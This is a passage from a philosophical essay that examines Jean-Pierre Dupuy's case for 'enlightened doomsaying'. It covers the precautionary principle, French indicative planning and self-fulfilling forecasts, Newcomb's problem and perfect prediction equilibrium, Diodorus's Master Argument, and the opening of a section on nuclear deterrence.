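This seems to conflict with his first argument, in which he held that the uncertainty about new threats is too deep for any research to remove. Now he says of the coming catastrophe, "There is no uncertainty here, or very little." He could reconcile the two by saying that people know a catastrophe will come but cannot know when or in what form, much as everyone knows they will die. That is coherent, but a government needs some idea of what form the catastrophe will take to do anything about it.

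If the danger is known, the precautionary principle isn't the relevant law. Article 3 of the same Charter, in Legislationline's text, imposes a separate duty to prevent environmental damage or at least limit it. A government that ignores a well-established threat is failing at prevention. Dupuy may be right that governments often fail at this, but that isn't a defect in the precautionary principle, which was written for uncertain cases.

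Doubt has also caused harm in such cases. For many years authorities discounted the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many workers. Perhaps some officials used the missing proof as an excuse. Even so, a law that removes the excuse is useful, because they then have to act or find another reason not to.

The contaminated blood case supports Dupuy a little better. Encinas de Munagorri (2000), in *Le principe de précaution*, lists it among the cases in the Kourilsky and Viney report. In 1985 France's national blood transfusion centre went on supplying haemophiliacs with clotting products for months after its managers learned that the stocks carried HIV, so uncertainty doesn't explain their failure to stop. But the managers also had stocks to use up and money to save, so it's hard to tell how much disbelief contributed.

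Dupuy relies mainly on the "inverse principle of risk evaluation" of David Fleming, an English researcher he doesn't name in either paper. It holds that communities admit a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If Fleming is right, the Barnier law had a weakness that Dupuy doesn't mention. It called for action only where effective measures were available at an acceptable cost, so a threat with no affordable remedy, which people are already inclined to deny, could also fall outside the law. The Charter partly corrected this by dropping the reference to cost.

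### Proportion and the worst case

Olivier Godard, an economist at the French national research centre CNRS, defends precaution as distinct from catastrophism. For him, it means acting early, in proportion to the plausible harm, and revising the measures as evidence comes in, rather than basing decisions on the worst imaginable scenario. In *Crises et précaution*, Godard and Lagadec also distinguish the reasoned use of the principle from the prevention of crises, and see strong tensions between the two. The distinction is useful because an official who mainly wants to avoid a public crisis will focus on whatever frightens people, which may not be what is most likely to hurt them.

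This is a good description of how to regulate a new crop or a food additive, but it is less helpful with threats whose scale nobody can estimate. Dupuy notes that if the damage is unknown, nobody can say which measures are proportionate to it, though he sets this objection aside as too easy. Often people can put rough limits on the harm, and then Godard's approach works. But a minister gets very little guidance from the word "proportionate" when the possible harm includes the collapse of a civilization.

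Stephen Gardiner, an American philosopher, proposed a core principle in 2006 for such cases. It applies maximin, but only under conditions that he adapts from Rawls. Without them the rule is absurd. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first to gain a single point in the worst case, even if the 15 is almost certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gardiner's four conditions:

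1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's principle avoids most of Dupuy's criticism. It doesn't assume that research will supply the missing probabilities, so it applies to objective uncertainty too. It also includes the explicit premise that some losses are unacceptable, which Dupuy tried to derive from moral luck. Its weak points are the second and fourth conditions. People in a poor country who need cheap electricity care a great deal about gains above the minimum, and calling a threat realistic requires a rough judgment of its likelihood, even without a number. Gardiner accepts that people will disagree about whether the conditions hold for the climate, but they would at least be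 debating the relevant questions.

### Whether a precise rule can be consistent

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any serious version of the precautionary principle, once it is precise enough to guide choices, conflicts with other reasonable rules. Defenders replied that he had assumed too much, for example that people can rank every outcome by value and likelihood. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves two similar results without those assumptions.

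The first concerns a rule under which two options are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, but one catastrophe would probably kill a thousand people and the other a million. The rule permits either option, though by common sense only the less deadly one is acceptable. Stewart recognises that a defender of the rule can avoid this problem by dropping the part about ties.

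His second result is harder to avoid. It concerns the rule that people must reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and the chances are not negligible. This rule almost immediately contradicts the claim that in at least one such case the benefits make the riskier option acceptable. The proof is so short that it hardly refutes precaution, but it means defenders must either allow no trade-offs in these cases or give up the rule.

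Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines the two obvious compromises. The first is to ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. A planner might then accept twenty small increases in risk, each for some benefit, and end up preferring her starting point, which makes her preferences circular. The second is to ignore any risk below a threshold. Twenty policies might each fall below the threshold but exceed it together, so she would have to assess all the policies she will ever consider at once, which nobody can do. Stefánsson's results don't apply under complete ignorance, when people cannot say which of two outcomes is more likely, but he thinks this almost never happens.

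Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning in turn. The planner starts with every probability estimate that she cannot rule out. She discards any option that is not best on at least one of them, then picks the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. This procedure can discard a safe compromise. Suppose policy A is worth 100 if a threat is unreal and 0 if it is real, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth 40 either way. If she can't rule out any probability, A or B always has an expected value of at least 50, so C is never best and she discards it in the first step, although it is the only policy that guarantees more than 0. Stewart grants that keen supporters of precaution may prefer to reverse the order and avoid catastrophe before maximising expected value, an approach that Paul Bartha and his co-authors have developed.

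Dupuy would probably refuse the trade-offs, since he says that people must avoid crossing an ecological threshold no matter what they give up to do so. He thereby avoids Stewart's contradiction, but he must then explain how small a chance of crossing would still override everything else. Gardiner's conditions are a better guide to choosing under uncertainty than anything in Dupuy's first two arguments. Dupuy's third argument is the one worth keeping, though as a claim about people and not as a case against the law, because a minister could follow a perfectly consistent rule, sign the assessment it required, and still not believe that the disaster would happen.

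## The French Plan: forecasts that bring about what they announce

Dupuy thinks people sometimes take an announced future as settled and act on it. His best example is the economic planning of post-war France, especially under Pierre Massé, an engineer and economist who headed the national planning commission from 1959 to 1966.

Jean Monnet founded the commission in 1946, after the war had wrecked much of French industry. A steelmaker could justify a new mill only if carmakers and builders were going to buy more steel, and they could expand only if more steel would be available. Each firm might sensibly wait for the others, and then nobody would invest.

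The planners tried to break this deadlock by publishing a shared forecast. Committees of employers, trade unionists and officials estimated what each industry could produce and what it would need, and the planners adjusted the figures until they were consistent. The Fourth Plan, for 1962 to 1965, aimed at growth of 5.5% a year. Massé's commission proposed 5% for the Fifth, to keep the economy from overheating. Someone who was only predicting growth would not lower the figure for that reason, so the Plan was partly a decision about the future as well as a prediction.

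Economists call this indicative planning. *Indicative planning* (Nielsen, 2008) explains that firms comply voluntarily and that the plan is meant to supply useful information that markets don't spread efficiently. If firms could have bought and sold steel for delivery five years ahead, they could have learned something about future demand from the price. No such market existed, and the Plan was a substitute for it.

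Dupuy relies on a summary by the French economist Roger Guesnerie, who wrote that the planners wanted an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable and sufficiently credible" to set off the actions that would make it real. Dupuy says this definition makes sense only in projected time, because it describes a loop. Firms invest because they expect growth, and their investment produces that growth.

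### Did firms follow the Plan?

French output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s, but Cave and Hare (1981), in *Indicative Planning in France*, report that many economists have wondered how much of the country's growth was due to planning. Italy and West Germany also grew quickly after the war, with much less planning. The French state also had stronger tools than a published forecast. It owned the railways and the electricity supply, and it could offer cheap loans and tax relief to firms that invested as the state wished. Firms that built what the Plan called for may have done so because they believed the forecast or because they wanted the loans and tax relief.

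The evidence on timing supports Dupuy somewhat better. *French planning and industrial policy* (1983) rates the contribution of planning as highly significant until the mid-1960s, which includes most of Massé's time in office. It says the contribution then declined for economic and political reasons, including the difficulty of regulating the whole of a complex industrial economy. But John McArthur and Bruce Scott, two Harvard business scholars who studied French companies in the 1960s, concluded that the Plan had little influence on company strategy. The Plan probably mattered most during reconstruction, when the state controlled much of the money for investment, so the effect of belief is also hardest to isolate in that period.

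A self-fulfilling forecast also had to involve everyone whose behaviour affected the outcome. As France opened its borders to trade, its firms depended more on German and Italian customers, who had taken no part in the Plan. Nielsen notes that indicative planning deals only with uncertainty that arises within the market, and leaves out shocks from technology or foreign trade. The Sixth Plan, for 1971 to 1975, projected growth of nearly 6% a year. Then the price of oil quadrupled, which confidence in the forecast could not have prevented, and in 1975 French output fell.

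### When a public forecast comes true

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so falsify itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two separate replies published in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered price forecasts. The American social scientist Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog.

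Both papers treat the outcome as a function of the forecast. If a forecaster announces x, people react, and the result is R(x). The forecast comes true only if

x = R(x)

and any x that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. Suppose the forecast is a share between 0 and 1. If the forecaster announces 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast. If he announces 1, it can't be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the difference R(x) − x starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the difference must be exactly zero somewhere along the way, and the forecast at that point comes true. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which gives the same result for many variables at once.

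For example, suppose drivers can choose between a main road and a side road. If the traffic service announces that a share x of drivers will take the main road, the share who actually take it is R(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x.

| Announced share on the main road | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |

Drivers crowd onto a road when the service announces that it will be quiet and stay away when it announces a jam. A forecast x comes true only if x = 0.8 − 0.6x, which gives 1.6x = 0.8, so x = 0.5.

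The theorem gives no method for finding this number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would need to know the whole function R, including how far people believe him, and might never learn it. In the traffic example, he could find the number by trial and error. If he announces 0.8 on Monday and then each day announces the share he saw the day before, his forecasts run 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and approach 0.5. This works because drivers' behaviour changes by less than the forecast does, and because there is a new rush hour every day, whereas a five-year plan offers far fewer trials.

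The 1954 result is also limited because it assumes that people's reactions to a forecast are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think such smooth reactions are socially unrealistic, one of whom concluded that the result hardly ever applies. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts must fail, but nobody has shown that a correct one is always available.

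Some situations have the opposite problem, in that more than one forecast would come true if everyone believed it. Palacio-Vera contrasts drivers, who avoid the road they expect others to take, with bank depositors, who do what they expect others to do. If depositors all believe that nobody will withdraw their savings, nobody needs to, but if they all expect a run on the bank, they cause one. Both forecasts are fixed points, and a trusted forecaster can choose which one to bring about.

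The deadlock that Monnet faced looks more like the bank example than the road example. Stagnation was a fixed point, because firms that expected it would not invest, and rapid growth may have been another. In Guesnerie's formula, the image must be credible because otherwise it isn't a fixed point, and desirable because there may be several fixed points to choose from. A target that comes true is also weak evidence of the Plan's influence. If France would have grown by 5.5% whatever the planners published, then R(x) = 5.5 for every x, and 5.5 is still a fixed point.

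### Forecasts, scenarios and prophecies

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2004) distinguish three ways of anticipating the future of a human system. The first, forecasting, treats it like a physical system, as when someone counts the cars on the main road every Friday and extends the trend. This method is legitimate when announcing the forecast doesn't affect the result, as with an eclipse.

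The French philosopher Gaston Berger named the second *prospective* in the 1950s, and it usually takes the form of the scenario method. Bertrand de Jouvenel, who belonged to the same movement, said that "there can be no science of the future", only the study of possible futures, which he called *futuribles*. A planner of this school would describe several possible Fridays, one for each policy the authorities might adopt. Dupuy and Grinbaum complain that the method confuses two reasons for having several scenarios. The future may be open because people have not yet decided what to do, or the planner may not know enough. The complaint is fair, because more research can help only with the planner's lack of knowledge.

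The third way is prophecy, in a secular and technical sense. The prophet takes account of how people will react to his forecast and looks for the fixed point, the forecast that comes true once they have reacted. In the road example, he announces 0.5. Dupuy and Grinbaum think modern societies are full of such prophets, who publish expected inflation, growth or election results while knowing, as their audience does, that people's own actions will produce that future. They think the scenario method leaves out the forecast's effect on what people do.

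The contrast is less sharp in practice. A scenario planner can ask how people will respond to each scenario once they read it. Massé himself wrote about *prospective*, and in the early 1960s he set up a group, which included Jouvenel, to think about the France of 1985. Massé, who is Dupuy's model prophet, evidently saw no conflict between exploring several futures and publishing one of them as a target.

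### Does a fixed point need a new kind of time?

Dupuy and Grinbaum claim that prophecy "requires a special metaphysics", which projected time supplies. The 1954 theory suggests that no special metaphysics is needed. It assumes only that a forecast causes people to act and that their actions cause a result, so each cause comes before its effect.

The theory even seems to depend on the branching picture that Dupuy wants to replace. To know that 0.5 is the right announcement, the traffic service must know that 68% of drivers would have taken the main road if it had announced 0.2. That is a claim about a branch that didn't happen. Projected time has no such branches, so it's hard to see what R's values for announcements other than 0.5 would describe.

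Dupuy could answer that projected time describes the view of the people inside the loop, while the planner who compares possible announcements stands outside it. A steelmaker who reads the Plan does take national growth as given and decides what to build. But he does so because one company is too small to change the national figure, just as a shopper takes the price of bread as given. He can treat the figure as fixed for his own purposes without thinking that the future is fixed. Economists already have a theory of this. In 1961 the American economist John Muth built on the 1954 results to propose rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts agree on average with what the economic model itself predicts. Dupuy concedes in a footnote that Guesnerie's wording reflects the spirit of that theory. (Modigliani and Simon, as it happens, both disliked it.)

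The Plan illustrates the loop between expectation and result, but it does not support the stronger claims of projected time, such as the claim that the past depends counterfactually on the future. On that claim, people would have acted differently if the future had been different. The planners never needed it, and Dupuy has to defend it on other grounds.

### Announcing a catastrophe

Dupuy wants people to coordinate on a future they fear, much as French firms coordinated on one they wanted. He tries to rewrite Guesnerie's formula so that the image of the future is catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them prevent that future, but he immediately sees that the result contradicts itself.

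The equation shows the contradiction. Let 1 mean that the catastrophe happens and 0 that it doesn't. If the forecaster announces the catastrophe, people believe him and prevent it, so R(1) = 0. If he announces safety, they carry on as before and the catastrophe comes, so R(0) = 1. Neither announcement comes true. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply, because it needs a continuous range of forecasts, and here there are only two.

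The judge in *Zadig*, whom Dupuy calls the killer judge, is in this predicament. He is a hermit who drowns a fourteen-year-old boy and explains that the boy would have murdered his aunt within a year. Dupuy also mentions Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", in which the police arrest future murderers whose crimes are foreseen by three mutants. The police chief, Anderton, reads a forecast that he will kill a man he has never met. In a second forecast, which takes account of his having read the first, he doesn't kill the man, but in a third, which takes account of the second, he does. The forecasts alternate, as R does, until Anderton decides to commit the murder to save the reputation of his police force.

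The forecaster could try to avoid this problem by announcing a probability. Suppose every percentage point of announced risk lowers the real risk by nine points until no risk is left, so that R(p) = 1 − 9p for small p. Then R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0 as before, but the reaction is now continuous and has a fixed point at p = 0.1. The only truthful forecast is therefore a 10% chance of catastrophe, which leaves that 10% chance in place. A forecast of zero risk comes true only if R(0) = 0, meaning that people would have been safe without any warning, so no forecast can both come true and be what eliminates the risk.

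If people react abruptly, a truthful forecast may be worse still. They might, for example, do everything necessary when the announced risk is at least 50%, and nothing when it is lower. Disaster would then never follow a forecast of 50% or more and always follow a lower one, so no single figure could come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who picks his figures partly at random can still match the results on average, even when reactions are abrupt. Here he could toss a coin each time between 49% and 50%, and disaster would follow about half the time, close to what he announced. Perdomo warns that forecasts accurate in this sense can be useless or undesirable. In this example they plainly are, since an alarmist who announced certain disaster every time would prevent every disaster, even though his forecasts would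 always be wrong.

This is no paradox in ordinary branching time, where a warning can be sound even if what it predicts never happens. Dupuy can't use that answer because he needs the catastrophe to be a fixed part of the future, and a catastrophe that people prevent isn't part of the future. In 2005 he wrote of this difficulty, "The paradox is unresolved," and then sketched a solution that leaves a small chance of an accident in the forecast.

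## Newcomb's problem: whether the past can depend on a choice

Dupuy uses a puzzle to defend the idea that the past can depend on the future. The American physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box or both. She knows that the day before, a predictor who is very rarely wrong put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

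| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice people make. Then the average winnings are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

This seems to settle the matter in favour of taking one box. Taking one box has the higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

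But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in each column of the table she gets $1,000 more by taking both. A friend who could see into the closed box would always tell her to take both, whatever he saw. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, also recommends taking both. *Can you control the past?* explains that her choice is evidence about what is in the box but does not affect it. Evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news, recommends taking only the closed box.

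People who take only one box usually leave with more money than people who take both. David Lewis, an American philosopher who would have taken both, replied that this proves nothing about rationality, because the predictor has decided to reward people who choose irrationally.

### Dependence without causation

Dupuy thinks the argument for two boxes confuses causation with counterfactual dependence. A depends counterfactually on B if A would have been different had B been different, whether or not B causes A. Shores, writing in Ankara, gives an example in *Diabolical Diagramming*. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, because nobody can travel that fast. So where he was a second ago depends on where he is now, though his present location didn't cause his earlier one.

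Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) apply this to the boxes in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*. Two-boxers reason in occurring time and hold the past fixed, so they assume that if the player had chosen differently, the prediction would have stayed the same and been wrong. One-boxers reason in projected time and let the past vary with the choice, so they assume that the prediction would have been different too, and still right. Neither assumption requires anything to travel back in time. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy conclude that both kinds of player are rational.

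Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, states the difference in notation that he takes from Lewis. "A > B" means that B is true in the closest possible world in which A is true. For every choice A and every statement Q about the past, the two-boxer accepts

Q ⇔ (A > Q)

so the past is the same whatever she chooses. For every choice A, the one-boxer accepts

A > (the predictor foresaw A)

so at least part of the past varies with her choice. She is still free, in Fourny's sense, because there is a possible world in which she chooses differently.

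The verdict that both players are rational seems too generous, because a player can't just decide what would have happened. Suppose, as the British statistician R. A. Fisher suggested, that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. A smoker who quit would get good news about her genes without changing them, so she would lose a pleasure for nothing. Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, compares her choice with behaviour that economists call irrational, such as spending more on a failing project because of what has already been spent. In each case, he says, the agent gives herself a power over the past and observes herself as if from outside. This may well describe how many people think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

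Lewis accepted that people sometimes let the past vary in this way, but he distrusted the habit. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But someone could argue that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis called the second argument "backtracking". He thought people normally keep the past as it was until shortly before the imagined change and then work forwards. If the player does that, the contents of the closed box stay the same whichever choice she imagines, so she should take both boxes.

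Lewis's method has a drawback. Cian Dorr points out in the *Philosophical Review* that if the past and the laws of nature together determine everything, then had someone blinked when she didn't, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis let the laws differ, in what he called a small miracle. Someone who would rather keep the laws has to let the past differ. *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* makes a similar point in defence of taking one box. Only one course of events is actual and people construct the others, so the others need not have the same past. This makes Dupuy's position less strange than it sounds. But the past might have differed only in the arrangement of a few particles, a much smaller difference than whether a box contains a million dollars.

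Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, suggests a better way to settle the dispute, by separating the counterfactuals people use to control things from those they use to weigh evidence. "If she took both boxes, the closed one would be empty" is a good inference for a bystander betting on the contents. It doesn't follow that she can fill the box by leaving the other one behind. The same goes for Fourny's example from physics, in which two distant physicists measure entangled particles along the same axis and always get matching results. Had one result been different, the other would have been too, but neither physicist chooses her result. Dupuy needs a dependence that people can use when deciding what to do, and these examples don't provide one.

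### The baker and his customer

Dupuy and his colleagues extend the one-boxer's reasoning to games in which players predict each other. In Fourny's version of the simplest such game, Peter, a baker, can keep his loaf or hand it to Mary, a customer. If he hands it over, Mary can pay or leave without paying.

| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Peter hands it over and Mary walks out | −1 | 2 |
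| Peter hands it over and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |

Most game theorists would solve this by backward induction, which starts from the last move. Once Mary has the loaf, she gets 2 by walking out and 1 by paying, so she walks out. Peter foresees this and keeps the loaf. Both get 0, although both would have preferred the sale.

Perfect prediction instead assumes that both players know the outcome in advance. Suppose Mary were to walk out without paying. Peter would know this and keep the loaf, so she would have no loaf to walk out with. Knowing the outcome would prevent it, so the players rule it out. Peter can then get 0 by keeping the loaf or 1 by handing it over, so he hands it over. Mary pays, because that is the only possibility left. The solution is (1, 1), which is another fixed point.

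Peter's part is easy to accept, but Mary's is much harder. According to Fourny, she reasons that if she walked out, Peter would have known it and she would never have had a decision to make. But she is already standing in the shop with the loaf in her hands. Newcomb's player doesn't know whether the million is there, whereas Mary is like a player who can see it through a glass box. Many one-boxers would then take both boxes. If Peter is even slightly fallible, Mary should also walk out according to evidential decision theory, because she already knows she has the loaf. So this kind of rationality demands more than taking one box in the original problem. Fourny accepts that some readers will find his claim too strong. He suggests that they think of Mary as willingly following a moral rule, as Kant envisaged, and adds that she only has to believe that Peter would have known.

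Mary can have an ordinary reason to be someone who pays, and it doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose Peter judges his customers correctly with probability p and hands over a loaf only to those he expects to pay. Someone who always pays gets 1 whenever he judges her correctly, for an average of p. Someone who never pays gets 2 whenever he misjudges her, for an average of 2(1 − p). The honest customer does better if

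p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

Peter trusts her because of her character, so the past doesn't have to depend on her present choice. This gives her a reason to become honest, though not a selfish reason to pay once she has the loaf. In practice, people deal with this problem by using contracts or asking for the money first.

### What the proofs establish

In a 2000 paper, Dupuy called this kind of solution a projected equilibrium. He conjectured that it always exists, that there is only one, and that no other outcome is better for every player. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy later proved all three conjectures and renamed it the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Their proof covers finite games without chance moves in which each player sees all earlier moves and is never indifferent between two outcomes. The players start at the first move and discard every outcome that would make the player moving there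 choose a move leading away from it. They then go to the only branch with outcomes left and repeat this until a single outcome remains.

Despite the third result, one player may still do worse than under backward induction, as Fourny and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we change only one payoff in the bakery example, so that Mary gets 3 instead of 0 when Peter keeps the loaf. Under backward induction he still keeps it, and she gets 3. Under perfect prediction he still hands it over, because only his own payoffs matter when he rules out her walking out. Mary then pays and gets 1, her worst result in the game.

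Mary ends up poorer here, so the one-boxers' usual argument, that they end up richer, doesn't support her choice. Her choice also conflicts with the authors' own account of rational play, in which a player considers how earlier players would have reacted to her choice. If Peter had expected her to walk out, he would have kept the loaf and she would have had 3. So she ought to be the kind of customer who walks out, but the authors' procedure has already excluded that choice as impossible.

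The theory does avoid a real problem with backward induction. In one game, a referee puts a dollar on a table and two players take turns. Each can take the pot and end the game, or leave it, in which case the referee adds a dollar. Whoever moves last will take the pot, so the player before should take it first, and so on back to the opening move, when the first player takes $1. But this argument works only if the second player would still believe that the first is rational after seeing him leave the dollar, which by the same argument no rational player would do. Perfect prediction assumes rationality only along the path that the players actually follow. In a version where the loser's share also grows, the theory implies that they leave the money until the end.

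Real players tend to do something in between. In 1992 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported an experiment in which American students played a similar game for money. The first player took the larger pile at once in 37 of 662 games, and both players passed at every move in 23. The outcome matched backward induction in about 6% of the games and perfect prediction in about 3%. The students had no reason to think they could predict each other perfectly, so these results don't affect the theorem. But they are evidence against the suggestion that the perfect prediction equilibrium also describes how people behave.

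When players choose without seeing each other's moves, there may be no such equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) extends the theory to these games and proves that, if there are no ties, they have at most one equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two people each gain by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the equilibrium is that both cooperate. But suppose that Peter and Mary must choose separately between two restaurants. Each would most like to meet at his or her own favourite, but would rather meet at the other's than not meet. The equilibrium would therefore have to be one of the two meetings, but the payoffs are symmetrical and favour neither restaurant, so there is no equilibrium.

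This limits the theory's usefulness to Dupuy. Governments that must cut emissions, or decide who will pay for the cuts, look more like the two diners than like the baker and his customer. They act at roughly the same time with poor knowledge of each other's plans, and they disagree about which solution is best. Fourny has also applied the theory to physics. In *Contingent free choice* he treats a quantum experiment as a game between physicists and the universe, hoping to predict results that standard theory leaves to chance. This speculation is interesting but only distantly related to the problem of getting people to believe in a catastrophe.

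### The Master Argument

Dupuy's claims about the past and the future also bear on one of the most famous arguments in ancient philosophy. Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of the late fourth century BC, argued that the following three propositions can't all be true:

1. Everything that is past and true is necessary.
2. The impossible does not follow from the possible.
3. Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

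Suppose a ship never sinks. By the third proposition, it could still sink tomorrow. But it was already true yesterday that the ship would never sink. That truth belongs to the past, so by the first proposition it is necessary and can't have been false. If the ship sank tomorrow, it would follow that yesterday's truth had been false. Something impossible would then follow from something possible, which the second proposition forbids.

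Diodorus gave up the third proposition and concluded that nothing is possible unless it is or will be true. According to *The Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus* (1992), a doctoral dissertation, the surviving accounts are too sketchy to show whether his own reasoning was valid. The weak point in the version above is the claim that yesterday's truth belongs to the past. William of Ockham objected in the fourteenth century that statements of this kind are about the past only in their wording. Yesterday, whether the ship would ever sink was a question about its future, and nobody could have settled it by inspecting the ship.

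The argument still interests philosophers because each way of resolving it gives a different picture of time. Rahman (2020), in *Jules Vuillemin on the Aristotelian Notion of the Possible*, notes that the French philosopher Vuillemin derived a classification of philosophical systems from his reconstruction of the argument.

Dupuy, like Diodorus, drops the third proposition. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, his 2005 Stanford paper, he writes that "the possible exists only in present and future actuality". But Diodorus reached this conclusion by holding the past fixed, while Dupuy lets the past depend on what people choose. Dupuy therefore gives up the first proposition as well, and needs other support for the conclusion. Fourny gives up only the first, and holds that both the past and the choice could have been different.

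The difference matters because the one-boxer has to think about a choice that she won't make. She reasons, "If I took both, the closed box would be empty." But if she is going to take one box, then taking both is impossible in projected time. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, every claim about what would happen if something impossible happened is true. "If I took both, the closed box would be full" would then also be true, and she would have no reason to prefer one box. Dupuy needs either a different account of counterfactuals or a way to keep both choices possible until she makes one.

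### Necessary only afterwards

Dupuy tries to keep alternatives possible by making necessity depend on time. In his view, a catastrophe may still fail to occur until it does. Its occurrence makes it true, from then on, that it had always been necessary. So until she chooses, Newcomb's player can still decide either way, and only afterwards does it become true that she could never have chosen otherwise.

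This gives the player her options back but makes the future less fixed. If the catastrophe can still fail to occur, people who look ahead face two possibilities, as they did in ordinary branching time. Dupuy responds by having them imagine looking back from a later date on the catastrophe as something that had to happen.

Shores considers a case in which people announce at t1 that the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place by a later date, t3, without saying when. If t3 arrives and nothing has happened, the announcement is then false. Dupuy can still say that it was true at t1, because he ties the truth of statements about necessity to the moment when people make them. Shores concludes that this makes the model logically consistent.

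Dupuy needs a true announcement of disaster to become false later. "It is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday because it is about a different day each time, but the announcement is about the same stretch of time at both dates. The American philosopher John MacFarlane has defended a milder view, on which a prediction may be neither true nor false when someone makes it and yet count as true when people look back on it. On that view, a prediction only gains a truth value and doesn't go from true to false. Dupuy can stipulate that change without contradicting himself, but it deprives the warning of its force. If people know at t1 that a true announcement of disaster may never come true, its truth gives them no more reason to be afraid than an ordinary warning would.

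Shores also wonders what would happen if date after date passed without the announced catastrophe. People would then have a record of the predicted paths and the different path that events took. A drawing of this record would look much like the branching tree that Dupuy wants to replace.

### Why do anything about a fixed future?

In projected time the future is also counterfactually independent of the present, meaning it would be the same whatever people did now. Dupuy compares it to the fate of Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother despite everything he and his parents do to avoid it. Yet Dupuy also says that present actions cause the future. *Diabolical Diagramming* examines how both can be true.

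At least in particular cases, one event can cause another without the second depending on the first. Suppose a woman takes a bus to work and arrives at nine, but would have taken a train and arrived at the same time if she had missed the bus. The bus caused her arrival at nine, but her arrival at nine didn't depend on it. But if she only cares about being at work by nine, she has no reason to run for the bus. Likewise, if the climate of 2100 would be the same whatever people burned today, nobody would have a reason to burn less for the sake of that climate.

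Newcomb's problem doesn't help Dupuy here. The one-boxer turns down $1,000 because she thinks she will go home with a million if she does and with $1,000 if she doesn't. Those are two different futures. If her future were independent of her choice, she would go home with the same amount either way, and there would be nothing to decide. Peter, too, hands over the loaf because he would otherwise end up with 0. At most, these examples support the view that the past depends on people's choices, and they presuppose that the future does too.

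Dupuy could say that the future is fixed only in the weaker sense that applied to the French planners, whose forecast had to still hold after people reacted to it. The proofs use this sense, which leaves everyone with reasons to act because Peter can still keep his loaf. But this sense doesn't require anything to be independent of what people do.

Dupuy could also rely on his suggestion that people can postpone a catastrophe without ever abolishing it. Most people know they will die and still look both ways before crossing the road, because they would rather die later. That is a good reason to act, and it doesn't require believing that the date is settled. But the date of a catastrophe is also part of the future, so if people can postpone the catastrophe, the future already depends on what they do.

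## Nuclear deterrence: a threat that works because it may fail

Dupuy took nuclear war as the model for enlightened doomsaying, and it interested him before he developed the general theory. *La dissuasion nucléaire* (Dupuy, 1998) assessed deterrence by the standards of ethics and prudence for the French defence procurement agency. Nuclear war interests him because everybody fears it and, though it has never taken place, it seems to have shaped what governments do for decades.

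To deter an attack is to prevent it by threatening to retaliate. Only the United States had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. IRIS's *La dissuasion nucléaire militaire* (2025), a paper from a French institute for strategic affairs, explains that the bomb became a weapon of deterrence once both sides could still retaliate after a first strike. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles gave the Soviet Union that ability from 1960. Strategists call the result mutual assured destruction, or MAD, because whoever attacked first would also be destroyed.

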